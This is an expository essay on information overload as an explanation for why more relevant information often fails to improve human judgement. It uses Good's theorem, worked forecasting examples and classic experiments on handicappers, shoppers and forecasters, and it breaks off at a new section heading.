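# Information overload as an explanation for why more relevant information fails to improve human judgement

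## Why more relevant information ought to help, and the argument that it can overload people

Information overload occurs when a person has more information than they can process with the time or memory available, and their judgement gets worse as a result. Psychologists and computer scientists have offered it to explain why people given more relevant information in experiments often judge no better, and sometimes judge worse. In the classic studies, participants became more confident but no more accurate. In a newer study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a predictive model. Those who could see the model's internals were worse at catching and correcting its large mistakes, "seemingly due to information overload".

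The result needs explaining because there is a good argument against expecting it. A sensible person can always ignore information, so it is hard to see how it could harm her if getting and using it takes no money or effort. The statistician I. J. Good turned this argument into a theorem in 1967. If overload happens, it must work by violating one of the theorem's conditions.

### Judging from cues

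Someone leaving home in the morning who wants to know whether it will rain in the afternoon can go by the radio forecast, the clouds or a neighbour's opinion. Each of these is a cue, a piece of information that helps to predict the thing she is judging. The afternoon's actual weather is the criterion, the true value or outcome she is trying to judge. These terms fit the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of judgement, in which the cues are directly available to the judge and the criterion is available only at a distance (Brunswik Society, 2025). Cues can mislead. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) mentions male toads that judge a rival's size in the dark by the pitch of his croak, although a tiny toad may have a deep croak.

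Task-relevant information is statistically related to the criterion, whether or not it adds anything to what the judge already has. For example, a neighbour who repeats the weather forecast is giving relevant information, because his opinion is correlated with the weather, but a listener who has already heard the same forecast learns nothing from him.

When the cue is the output of an AI system, researchers are interested in error detection and overreliance as well as average accuracy. Error detection means noticing that the output is wrong and giving a better answer. Overreliance means accepting the output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs overreliance with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

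A person can catch plenty of errors by distrusting everything, so a count of caught errors is a poor measure of skill. Sensitivity is how well a person tells correct outputs from wrong ones, apart from any general readiness to accept or reject. The measure comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers pick signals out of noise, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. If *H* is the share of wrong statements that a checker corrects, and *FA* the share of true statements that she changes, her sensitivity is

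$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A checker who corrects 80% of the errors and spoils 20% of the true statements has a *d'* of 1.68. Another who corrects only 50% but spoils only 5% has a *d'* of 1.64. She intervenes less readily, but she tells right from wrong almost equally well. Someone who changes 80% of everything scores zero. Signal detection theorists call the readiness to intervene the "criterion", which clashes with the meaning above, so "threshold" is the safer word for it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two ways of presenting AI support can produce the same accuracy while one of them has shifted the user's threshold.

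### Good's theorem

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the answer and its history. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage had proved one in 1954.

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts. Each hypothesis $H_i$ about the world has some probability, and act *j* yields utility $u_{ij}$ if $H_i$ is true. Without further evidence she picks the single act with the highest expected utility. Alternatively she can first make a free observation with possible results $E_k$, revise her probabilities, and pick the best act for whichever result she gets. Good showed that

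$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the agent chooses separately for each result, while on the right she makes one choice for all of them. Choosing separately cannot give her a lower expected utility, because she can still make the same choice for every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare a government that gives each state the tax regime that suits it best with one that imposes a single regime on the whole country. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes Savage's version of the point, that "the person is free to ignore the observation". If a correct judgement is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, expected utility is the chance of being right, so the theorem implies that a free cue never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected accuracy.

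Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean that the reasoner gives up nothing for the information, not even time or other opportunities. She must also update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The observation itself must not affect what she is betting on. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add some technical requirements on her probabilities and cite those who showed that the theorem fails without each condition. Some of these failures are remote from everyday judgement. For example, Wheeler describes a game in which a player does worse once she is informed, because her opponent knows this and plays differently.

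Another failure is closer to the subject because it depends on limited perception. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in sixty directions. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. Two of these three candidates are even if the true number is odd, and odd if it is even, so the glance always supports the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. A person who plans to bet on odd or even would therefore do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether this correctly describes what someone learns from a glance.

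The guarantee also holds only in expectation. A good forecast is still wrong on some days.

### A relevant cue that is worth nothing

Suppose that 60% of afternoons at this time of year are dry and 40% are wet. Someone with no cues does best by judging every afternoon to be dry, which is right 60% of the time.

Now suppose there is also a free radio forecast that is right 70% of the time, whether the afternoon turns out dry or wet. Of 100 afternoons, 60 are dry, and the forecast is right on 42 of them. The other 40 are wet, and it is right on 28. The afternoon is therefore dry after 42 of the 54 dry forecasts and wet after 28 of the 46 rain forecasts. The best policy is to follow the forecast, which raises accuracy to 70%.

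Next a neighbour offers his opinion, also free. He is right 60% of the time, and his errors have nothing to do with the forecaster's. An ideal reasoner who combines both cues with the 60/40 starting point arrives at this:

| Forecast | Neighbour | Chance of a dry afternoon | Best judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 84% | Dry |
| Dry | Rain | 70% | Dry |
| Rain | Dry | 49% | Rain |
| Rain | Rain | 30% | Rain |

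The best judgement matches the forecast in every row, so accuracy stays at 70%. The third row is close, since in 100 afternoons that combination comes up 10.8 times with a dry afternoon and 11.2 times with a wet one. The neighbour's opinion is relevant and changes the reasoner's confidence a good deal, but it doesn't improve her accuracy. If he were right 65% of the time, she would side with him in the third row and her accuracy would rise to 71.9%.

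Good's theorem allows for this, because an observation raises expected utility only when no single act is best whatever the observation turns out to be. Wheeler describes the exception as the case where the observation is irrelevant, meaning statistically independent, but the example of the neighbour shows that this is too narrow. Whether an observation helps also depends on what the judgement is for. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20% would leave it at home only when both cues pointed to dry weather, so the neighbour's opinion would be worth having for her.

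### The overload argument

Even free information takes people time to review. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, were designing screens for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. They started from the result in decision theory that free information can only help, but pointed out that an engineer in a crisis needs time to review what is on the screen, and that confusion over a lot of data can itself cause delays and errors. Their measure of a display's net value accounts for the harm done by delay, so it can be negative even when every reading on the screen is relevant.

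The effort of absorbing information does not produce overload by itself, though. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), a rational agent loses a little utility with each piece of evidence she absorbs, and stops reading once the next piece is worth less than that loss. A person ends up worse off only if she reads past that point, uses her limited attention on the wrong items, or combines what she has read incorrectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines one way of combining information incorrectly, correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping sources as independent. In the weather example, suppose the neighbour's opinion also reaches her through his wife, and she counts it twice. She will wrongly overrule a forecast of rain whenever the couple expect a dry day, and her accuracy will fall from 70% to 69.6%.

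The overload explanation can be set out as five steps.

1. People can process only so much information in the time a judgement takes.
2. With a few cues they use heuristics, simple rules that deliberately ignore part of the information, and these are near-optimal: almost as accurate as the best available method on the same task.
3. Extra task-relevant information therefore has little to add.
4. It still takes attention, and can displace the information that mattered.
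5. So accuracy stays flat or falls, and people miss the mistakes of AI systems.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein are the main source for the first two steps. They used computer simulations to test which simple algorithms could make "near-optimal inferences" under limited time and knowledge. The simulations show how well a simple rule can perform, but not whether people use such rules. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, offer some support from human data. Across 259 task environments in 78 papers, they found fairly high accuracy on average, though this is still some way short of near-optimal.

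Step (3) does not follow from step (2) without a further assumption that the new cues are weak or largely repeat the old ones. A person may make perfect use of the cues she has and still gain from a much better one she has not read. The woman who follows the radio forecast is using it optimally, but a radar image that was right 90% of the time would still raise her accuracy from 70% to 90%. Whether the assumption holds depends on the task, so experimenters have to check it case by case.

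Attention comes in at step (4), which some papers assume more than they test. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), for instance, proposes that financial analysts who already have too much to read will become less accurate when an AI tool gives them still more, because they will fail to combine it all. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it also covers the extra work of verifying the tool's output.

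### Flat accuracy and falling accuracy

The conclusion in (5) combines two findings that need different premises. Accuracy can stay flat even when nothing is wrong with the judge. The neighbour's opinion leaves even an ideal reasoner with unlimited attention at 70%, so steps (1) and (4) aren't needed to explain flat accuracy. An experimenter who finds it has to show that the added cues could have improved accuracy before blaming the participants. Accuracy may also stay flat because reduced attention to the old information cancels a gain from the new.

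Falling accuracy is stronger evidence that something has gone wrong, because a reasoner who met Good's conditions would on average do no worse with more information. Suppose the woman has time for only one cue before her bus leaves. If she always uses the forecast, she is right 70% of the time. If the neighbour catches her at the gate on half of all mornings and she goes by his opinion instead, her accuracy drops to 65%. Step (4) explains the drop, because she has swapped a better cue for a worse one, even though both were relevant.

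Even so, a fall in accuracy does not establish that people were overloaded. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) distinguish an accuracy-effort trade-off, in which people give up some accuracy to save work, from a less-is-more effect, in which more information or computation lowers accuracy even when neither takes any effort. They found the less-is-more effect in computer comparisons, where a regression that estimated many weights from limited data fitted past cases well but predicted new cases worse than a simple rule did. Overload cannot explain this result, because a computer running a regression has no limited attention to exceed. Gigerenzer and Brighton present the result as a challenge to Good's view, but his theorem concerns an agent who has a complete set of probabilities and updates them correctly, which is not true of a regression fitted to a small sample.

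Missed AI errors need to be measured separately, because they barely change average accuracy when errors are rare. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and its user never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If she catches four of the five errors, she ends with 99 right answers. If she catches only one, she ends with 96, so her accuracy falls by just three percentage points even though she catches three quarters fewer errors.

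In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged a language model's answers to difficult questions, and some also received AI-generated guidelines on what to research. The guidelines brought no detectable improvement overall, and in the first wave of the study, the participants who had them did worse on all three main measures, including the share of questions they answered correctly. Added mental load is one of several explanations the study considers. A shortage of time is unlikely to be the full explanation, because participants in the second wave were explicitly allowed to go beyond twenty minutes and few did.

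## Experiments in which accuracy stays flat while confidence grows

The best-known evidence of flat accuracy comes from experiments in which people judge the same case several times, with more information each time. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists of varying experience a case file on a relatively normal person. The file had four sections covering successive periods of the person's life. After each section the psychologists answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp had the answers. Their confidence rose strongly as they read on but their accuracy hardly improved, according to the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter the CIA published for intelligence analysts and their managers.

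### Handicappers and football experts

Paul Slovic set out to study overload itself in an experiment he described in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to financial researchers. The participants were eight expert handicappers, who forecast the results of horse races. Slovic showed each of them a list of 88 variables, such as how long ago a horse had last raced and how successful its jockey had been. Each handicapper chose the five he would most want to have, then the 10, 20 and 40. The handicappers then ranked the top five horses in 40 real races, using data that did not identify the horses. They ranked every race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 of their chosen variables, and gave their confidence each time.

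With five variables, they picked the winner 17% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing in a ten-horse race. Collins's *Additional information* gives their average confidence at this stage as 19%, which was about right. With 40 variables, they still picked 17% of the winners, but their confidence had risen to more than 30%.

The flat curve is an average, and Slovic called it "somewhat misleading" in the talk, long extracts of which appear in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020). With more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. Chance could explain much of this variation. A handicapper who is right 17% of the time picks about seven winners in 40 races, so one extra winner raises his accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

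The handicappers also chose their own variables. Each began with the five he rated most useful, so he thought the ones he added later were less useful. If he judged them well, his accuracy might have stayed flat even with unlimited attention, just as the neighbour's opinion added nothing to the weather forecast.

Flat accuracy also doesn't show whether the handicappers were overloaded, because they could have kept using only their first five variables even when they had 40. However, Slovic's data on consistency suggest that the extra variables did affect their judgements, though erratically. When the handicappers judged a race a second time, their rankings often changed, and the changes were larger when they had more variables. Better information may have helped them while the added inconsistency hurt them, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

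*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three later studies. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). In that study, experts on American college football predicted the winner and the points margin in games between unnamed teams. They started with six performance measures, such as the average number of yards a team had gained per game. They received six more in each of four further rounds and made a new prediction every time. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, and their confidence from 68% to 79%.

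| Task | Items of information | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse races | 5 | 17% | 19% | 2 |
| Horse races | 10 | 17% | 24% | 7 |
| Horse races | 40 | 17% | over 30% | over 13 |
| Football games | 6 | 63% | 68% | 5 |
| Football games | 30 | 67% | 79% | 12 |

The football experts' accuracy changed by four percentage points, which would matter to anyone who bet regularly, although Markman treats it as unchanged. Tsai and colleagues make the more careful claim that confidence increases more than accuracy does.

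### Why the gap matters

Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence overprecision, which *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) distinguishes from other kinds. It can be expensive. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 4 to 1 on a horse, so a bet breaks even if the horse has a 20% chance of winning. With five variables, a handicapper thinks the chance is 19% and declines the bet. With 40 variables, he thinks it is 30% and accepts. The true chance is still 17%, so he loses an average of 15 pence for every pound he stakes. Collins suggests that this loss of calibration may outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

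The gap between confidence and accuracy is also harder to excuse than flat accuracy, because an ideal reasoner's average confidence in her best judgement equals her expected accuracy. In the weather example, the neighbour's opinion moves her confidence to anything from 51% to 84% on particular days, but her average stays at 70%, the same as her accuracy. If someone's confidence, averaged over many cases, keeps rising while their accuracy doesn't, they are not reasoning ideally.

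None of the five steps in the overload argument concerns confidence, so the argument cannot explain this rise on its own. Tsai and colleagues suggest a further premise, that people do not take into account the mental limits that stop them from using extra information well, so their confidence grows as if they had used all of it well. Markman adds that having more information makes it easier to pick out the items that fit a conclusion one already holds.

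People may also misremember how they reached their judgements. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the price growth of 50 securities and then said how much weight they had given each variable. In this and similar studies, a statistical model fitted to the experts' actual judgements described those judgements better than the experts' own accounts did. The experts relied on a few major variables and overestimated the importance of minor ones. The psychologist R. N. Shepard speculated in 1964 that people remember having attended to every factor at some time, but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once.

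Repetition may also contribute to the effect. In Oskamp's, Slovic's and the football experiments, people judged the same case several times, with more information each time. By the last round they had also spent longer on the case and committed to several answers, which alone might make them more confident. Anyone who stuck to a first answer would have flat accuracy without being overloaded. A comparison group that judged the same case repeatedly without new information would show how much of the effect comes from repetition.

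### Stock prices

*Information Illusion* (Oehler, Horn and Wendt, 2025) avoided this problem by using a different stock for each amount of information. In the study, 196 business administration undergraduates forecast three stock prices three months ahead, with prizes of up to €20 for the most accurate. For one stock, the students saw only a price chart and past returns for the stock and the market. For another, they also saw figures from the company's accounts, such as total assets and operating profit. For the third, they saw all of this plus further facts, such as the number of employees and the location of the headquarters.

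The extra information changed neither the students' forecasts nor their accuracy. They felt better informed, giving higher ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 for whether they had received all the relevant information, but they did not become more hopeful of winning. The less overconfident students lowered their estimates of their chances and winnings to more realistic levels, while the more overconfident students did not.

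This is weak evidence for overload. Oehler and colleagues deliberately included information that might not help anyone predict prices, and price movements over three months are hard to predict from any information. Since the forecasts did not change, the students may have ignored what they couldn't use, as Savage said a person is free to do. The comparison is also flawed, because every student saw the stock with the least information first, and it was always the same stock, with no overall trend in its price. Oehler and colleagues varied the order and the price trend for the medium and large amounts of information, so only the comparison between those two avoids this problem.

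### Cases of real decline

Accuracy did fall in an experiment on professional basketball. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of games from the teams' win records and the half-time score. Half of the participants also saw the teams' names. These participants relied less on the statistics, partly because they tended to pick familiar teams against the odds, and this made their predictions less accurate. Yet the names made basketball fans more confident, and the fans believed that the names helped them. When fans bet real money in another experiment, those who knew the names earned less.

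Repetition cannot explain this result, since different people saw the two versions. The result is a good example of step (4), in which new information displaces better information, but a much less convincing example of overload. Two win records, a score and two names are not a lot to process, though a name may remind a fan of much more. The simplest interpretation is that people gave the names too much weight, which they could do even with unlimited time.

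Handzic (2001), in *Does More Information Lead to Better Informing?*, also found a decline, and checked that the extra cues could have improved accuracy. Twenty-eight graduate students managed an imaginary ice-cream firm at Bondi Beach in Sydney and decided each day how much to produce for the next. Half had one cue to demand and half had three: temperature, sunshine and the number of visitors. A regression on one cue explained 66% of the variation in sales, and one on all three explained 87%.

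The students with three cues nevertheless did worse. Handzic divided each student's error by the error of a naive rule, which was to produce whatever quantity had sold that day. The average ratio was 0.94 for students with one cue and 1.15 for those with three, so the second group would have done better to follow the naive rule. The ratio of the students' errors to those of the regressions also rose, from 2.70 to 4.00, but this comparison is less informative. The regression's error shrinks as cues are added, so the ratio would have risen even if the students had been as accurate with three cues as with one.

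The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence, because each group had only 14 students and the tests count each student's 30 decisions as if they came from separate people. The students also earned nothing for good decisions, and nobody told them how to combine the cues. Those with three cues had to learn three relationships instead of one, and may have learned each badly because they had too little experience. More time to think about each decision might not have helped with that.

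According to Handzic's review of earlier work, Davis, Lohse and Kottemann found in 1994 that extra information made people more confident in their forecasts of company earnings but substantially less accurate, whether the information was new or redundant. Overlap between cues could explain why redundant information didn't improve the forecasts, but not why it made them worse.

### Cases of improvement

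Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, found almost the reverse of the usual pattern. Some participants gave a single best estimate of each quantity. Others gave a range, with a 5% chance that the true value lay below it and a 5% chance that it lay above. These ranges contained fewer than 90% of the true values, so the participants were overconfident. With more information, however, they gave wider ranges and made less extreme predictions. Their predictions also became more accurate, and both the wider ranges and the greater accuracy reduced their overconfidence.

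One possible reason is that several cues can conflict, which reminds people how uncertain they should be. The Center for the Study of Intelligence notes that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence. But in a 1988 study by the same two researchers, undergraduates who had more information about baseball teams predicted the teams' results both more accurately and more confidently, which suggests that some of the confidence that comes with information is justified.

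In a 1980 experiment by Casey, loan officers with a moderate amount of information predicted bankruptcies significantly better than those with less, but those with the most information showed no such gain. Handzic connects results like this with an older theory that performance follows an inverted U, first rising and then falling as information increases. Limited attention would explain this pattern, because extra cues should help until the limit is reached. Overload fits this pattern better than it fits Slovic's results, in which handicappers became no more accurate even between five and ten variables. A limit on attention explains those results only if five variables had already reached it.

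Handzic cites two earlier studies in which extra information improved accuracy, six in which accuracy changed little or not at all, and a smaller number in which performance got worse. The tasks and performance measures varied too much for these counts to be a good guide to how often extra information helps, but the studies rule out any general claim that more information doesn't help.

The evidence is also mixed when people decide for themselves how much to look up. The Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that medical students who emphasised thorough collection of information made less accurate diagnoses than average. It credits the more accurate diagnoses to forming hypotheses early and searching for information that would test them. But students may collect more information because they don't know what to look for, so thoroughness may not have caused the errors. *The role of actively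 open minded thinking*, by contrast, links prediction errors to searching too little.

### Making up one's mind early

Extra information will also have little effect if people have made up their minds before they reach it. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) report seven studies, with more than 2,000 participants, that tested whether people foresee this. In the first, some participants looked at up to 40 similar abstract paintings, one at a time, and stopped when they knew whether they liked the style. Others saw a sample and predicted how many paintings they would need. They predicted an average of 16.3, but those who did the task needed only 3.5. Those who did the task were not hurrying to finish, because they knew they would have to view all 40 anyway.

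People also overestimated how much evidence they would need for other judgements. They expected to need 3.6 small cups of a vegetable juice to decide whether they liked it, but needed 1.5. They expected to see about five bad results or bad deeds in a row before judging someone harshly, but did so after three or four. Never-married people thought they would need 211 days on average to be sure that they had met their lifelong partner, while married people recalled needing 173. This last comparison is less convincing because the two groups differ in many other ways and the difference in days was only of borderline significance.

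Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the effect in 2024, according to *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Only 14 of the 26 replications in their project found a significant effect in the same direction as the original study.

Most of these judgements, such as whether someone likes a painting, cannot be right or wrong, so the studies show how soon people decide rather than how accurate they are. In one exception, participants guessed the winners of 20 US Senate elections after seeing photographs of the candidates for between one and five seconds. Klein and O'Brien conclude that people overpay for extra viewing time. But they had picked the elections in which a first impression of competence best predicted the winner, so a longer look had little to add. They accept that when more information would change people's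 judgements, the same misperception could lead people to gather too little.

Deciding early is different from being overloaded. Someone who has settled on an opinion after four paintings is not struggling to process the other 36. If Slovic's handicappers did the same, they chose a winner from their first five variables, and the other 35 raised their confidence without changing their choice. That would explain both of his main results without assuming any limit on attention. It does not explain why their rankings became less consistent as they received more variables. That inconsistency suggests they were still trying to use the new information.

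## What information overload is, and how it differs from similar problems

The overload argument starts from a limit on how much information people can process. This limit harms judgement only if the extra information makes people use the good items less, or combine them less well, than they would have without it.

### From short-term memory to the inverted U

Accounts of overload usually start with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven". Miller described two limits that happen to be similar in size. Listeners who had to identify tones by their pitch could reliably tell only about six apart, and people who heard a list could repeat back about seven items. Memory holds these items as what Miller called chunks, familiar units that can be large or small. The letters FBI are one chunk to someone who knows the abbreviation and three to someone who doesn't. The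 number of items on a page is therefore a poor measure of the load on the reader. One of Slovic's handicappers, for example, might reduce ten figures about a horse's recent races to the single chunk that the horse is out of form.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, was more concerned with attention. He wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", since time spent on one item can't be spent on another. He called reasoning under such limits bounded rationality. *Indigenous trans-systemics* quotes a passage in which he traces the limits to the information people have, "the cognitive limitations of their minds" and the finite time they have to decide. Cognitive limits matter even when nothing is hidden. In chess, an example of Simon's that appears in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, both players can see the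 whole board, but neither can work out everything that would follow from a move.

The idea that performance rises and then falls with information load comes from Schroder, Driver and Streufert's 1967 book *Human Information Processing*. *The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload* (Rötzel, 2024) describes their inverted-U curve, which plots the amount of information a decision maker integrates into her decision against the amount she receives. The amount she integrates rises to a peak and then falls, and overload is everything to the right of that peak.

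Researchers often treat the vertical axis as if it were accuracy, and Rötzel's own diagram labels it decision-making performance. But a manager who drops six weak cues and keeps one strong cue uses less information and may judge just as well, as heuristics are supposed to allow. However, Rötzel cites experiments by Chewning and Harrell in which decision performance fell rapidly beyond a certain point.

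### Too little time and too little memory

The curve does not show what goes wrong past the peak. People may run out of time to read everything, or they may read it all but be unable to combine it because they cannot hold enough of it at once in working memory, the small store for what a person is currently thinking about.

Suppose a file contains five strong cues and its reader has time for five items. If a colleague adds fifteen weak cues and shuffles the pages, a reader who starts at the top sees only 1.25 strong cues on average. If the strong cues stay on the first page, the additions do no harm. A time limit therefore hurts people only when they can't tell in advance which items to read, or when sorting the items uses up their reading time.

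When the limit is memory, the reader may get through all twenty items but forget the third by the time she reaches the eighteenth. More time would help her only if she used it to reread or take notes. A good summary should help her however much time she has.

Chervany and Dickson found something similar in *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* (1974). Twenty-two graduate business students spent a weekend making decisions for a simulated production business. Those who received the data as simple descriptive statistics made better decisions than those who received it raw. The students had the whole weekend, so a lack of reading time probably doesn't explain the difference. Students with the summaries had less combining to do, but they also had less arithmetic to do, which they might have got wrong for reasons other than overload.

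*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two more recent experiments on summaries, with 54 people in each. Participants uncovered facts about two options, one at a time, and then chose between them. Some could ask an AI assistant to summarise their notes. The assistant was supposed to restate only what they had already recorded, so it should not have helped someone with a perfect memory. Yet participants decided more accurately with its help, especially when it was hard to predict how much further searching would reveal. This suggests that memory was limiting their decisions, but the assistant also asked people what they still needed to know, which may have improved their search.

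### Jacoby's shoppers

The best-known attempt to find a decline in decision quality at high information loads came from consumer research. In 1974 Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn asked people to choose a laundry detergent from 4, 8 or 12 brands, with 2, 4 or 6 items of information about each. Participants also described their ideal detergent, and a choice counted as correct if it was the brand closest to that ideal. The researchers multiplied brands by items to get a total load of 8 to 72. They concluded that high loads made people worse at finding the right brand, even though people felt more satisfied and less confused. Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, repeated the exercise with 192 housewives, again varying the number of brands and the amount of information about each. They thought the results tended to confirm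 that there is a limit to how much information consumers can use.

Russo, Summers and Wilkie all published objections in the same year. Their main objection was that adding brands makes the best one harder to pick by luck, whether or not anyone is overloaded. Someone who picks at random will find the best of four brands 25% of the time, but the best of twelve only 8% of the time. Measuring load as brands times items hides this problem, because twelve brands with two items each and four brands with six items each both count as a load of 24. When the critics, including Russo in his reanalysis "More Information Is Better", looked at the amount of information per brand separately, more of it tended to go with better choices.

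Counting correct choices also ignores how bad the wrong ones are. Suppose each brand's suitability for a shopper is a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The best of four brands scores 80 on average, and the second best of sixteen scores about 88. A shopper who picks the second best of sixteen has made a "wrong" choice, but is typically better off than one who picks the best of four.

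Naresh Malhotra reported in 1982 that people made worse choices when they had ten or more alternatives, or information on fifteen or more attributes. The result for attributes is harder to dismiss, because adding attributes, unlike adding alternatives, does not change the odds of guessing correctly. Jacoby himself concluded in 1984 that consumers could be overloaded but generally would not be, because they stop taking in information well before that point.

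Online shoppers seem to behave as Jacoby expected. In *Do People Really Experience Information Overload While Reading Online Reviews*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2015) ran two studies with 1,783 participants, showing them between zero and 3,000 reviews of a product. They found no clear evidence that overload increased with the number of reviews, and participants relied on very few of them.

### Quantity and quality

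Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin tried in 1987 to separate the amount of information from its usefulness. They defined quality as how far the available information helps someone work out an option's true value to her, according to NYCU's *Staelin Richard*, a university web page about Staelin's work. An extra item usually adds to both quantity and quality, and overload occurs when the harm from the added quantity exceeds the benefit from the added quality. Their data supported this account, since decisions got worse as quantity rose and better as quality rose.

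Meyer and Johnson (1989) replied in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* that the data did not unambiguously demonstrate overload. They argued that the same method could have produced similar results even if consumers could process unlimited information.

An invented example shows how a statistical model can produce such a result. A shopper with unlimited processing ability sees one, two or three items of information about each product, starting with the most important. "Importance covered" is the share of what she cares about that those items describe.

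| Items shown | Importance covered | Her accuracy | 25 + (150 × importance) − (25 × items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 60 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 80% | 80 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 85% | 85 |

The formula in the last column fits her accuracy exactly. It implies that each extra item lowers her accuracy by 25 percentage points when quality is held constant, although she improved each time and was never overloaded. The apparent harm comes from fitting a straight line to gains that level off.

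Keller and Staelin replied in the same issue of the journal with *Assessing Biases in Measuring Decision Effectiveness and Information Overload*. As the title suggests, the argument had shifted to measurement. Their definition remains useful because it doesn't treat every extra item as a burden. But it describes a net loss without identifying the cause, so a result could meet the definition even if limited capacity played no part in it.

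Repeating an item is a simpler way to add quantity without quality. In *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, Hwang, Lin and Lin pooled 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy and found that both repeated and more diverse information lowered decision quality. This is better evidence that quantity can hurt, at least in that kind of task. It still doesn't establish overload, because people may have counted the repeated item twice, like the woman who heard her neighbour's opinion again from his wife.

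### A mathematical account of overload

*Information overload for (bounded) rational agents* (Pothos, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a more precise account of how too much information could affect someone who is trying to be rational. Its example is two people, Alice and Bob, who want to reason by Bayes' rule, keep up with the relevant information and put their egos aside. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that if the two start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, they cannot go on disagreeing. Pothos and colleagues ask why well-meaning people so often continue to disagree.

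Alice is trying to make up her mind about Brexit. Nine yes-or-no questions bear on it, such as whether leaving would be good for the economy. The main question makes ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. To reason consistently about these questions as a full Bayesian, Alice needs a probability for every combination. With *n* questions and *k* possible answers to each, she needs about *kⁿ* probabilities.

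Pothos and colleagues then estimate how much information it takes to store them. Recording *D* numbers finely enough to tell them apart takes about *D* log₂ *D* bits, so the total is

$$k^n \log_2 k^n$$

Ten yes-or-no questions require 10,240 bits, and fifteen require 491,520. Each further question slightly more than doubles the number of bits. Using a sample of the combinations would only delay the problem.

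Alice therefore has to simplify. She could use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which questions depend directly on which others. If each question depends on only *m* others, she needs roughly *n* × *kᵐ* probabilities. With ten questions and *m* = 3, that is 80 probabilities. Storing them takes about 506 bits, plus a smaller amount for the diagram.

Alternatively, she could sort the questions into separate compartments, such as finance and immigration, and reason consistently within each but not between them. Pothos and colleagues model this with the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but none of the physics. Nine yes-or-no questions would normally need a space of 512 dimensions. Divided into three compartments of three, they need only eight dimensions, although Alice must also store how the compartments relate to one another.

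Both methods save an enormous amount, but under either one Aumann's theorem no longer guarantees agreement, and Alice and Bob can disagree permanently. They are unlikely to draw the same network, because their experience and education differ and people find it hard to put the assumptions behind a network into words. With compartments, they may even attach different meanings to the same question. If Alice thinks about the price of imported cheese in connection with immigration, and Bob in connection with finance, they can argue about it without realising that they are answering different questions.

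The damage depends on several assumptions besides a large number of questions. The burden grows so quickly because Alice tries to allow for every possible connection between the questions. In the weather example, where the cues' errors were unrelated, a reasoner with nine yes-or-no cues would need only 19 numbers: the base rate and two figures for each cue. Alice can simplify without harm by leaving out connections that don't exist. If she leaves out real ones, her judgement suffers, and she can't agree with Bob if he leaves out different ones.

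Pothos and colleagues derive lasting disagreement, not lower accuracy, from their model, and they tested no human participants. They also don't estimate how many bits a person can manage, so the model can't predict where overload begins. The model does give step (1) of the overload argument a clear mechanism, in which the work of combining information grows much faster than the amount of information. This mechanism is closer to the memory limit than to a shortage of reading time.

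### Too many options
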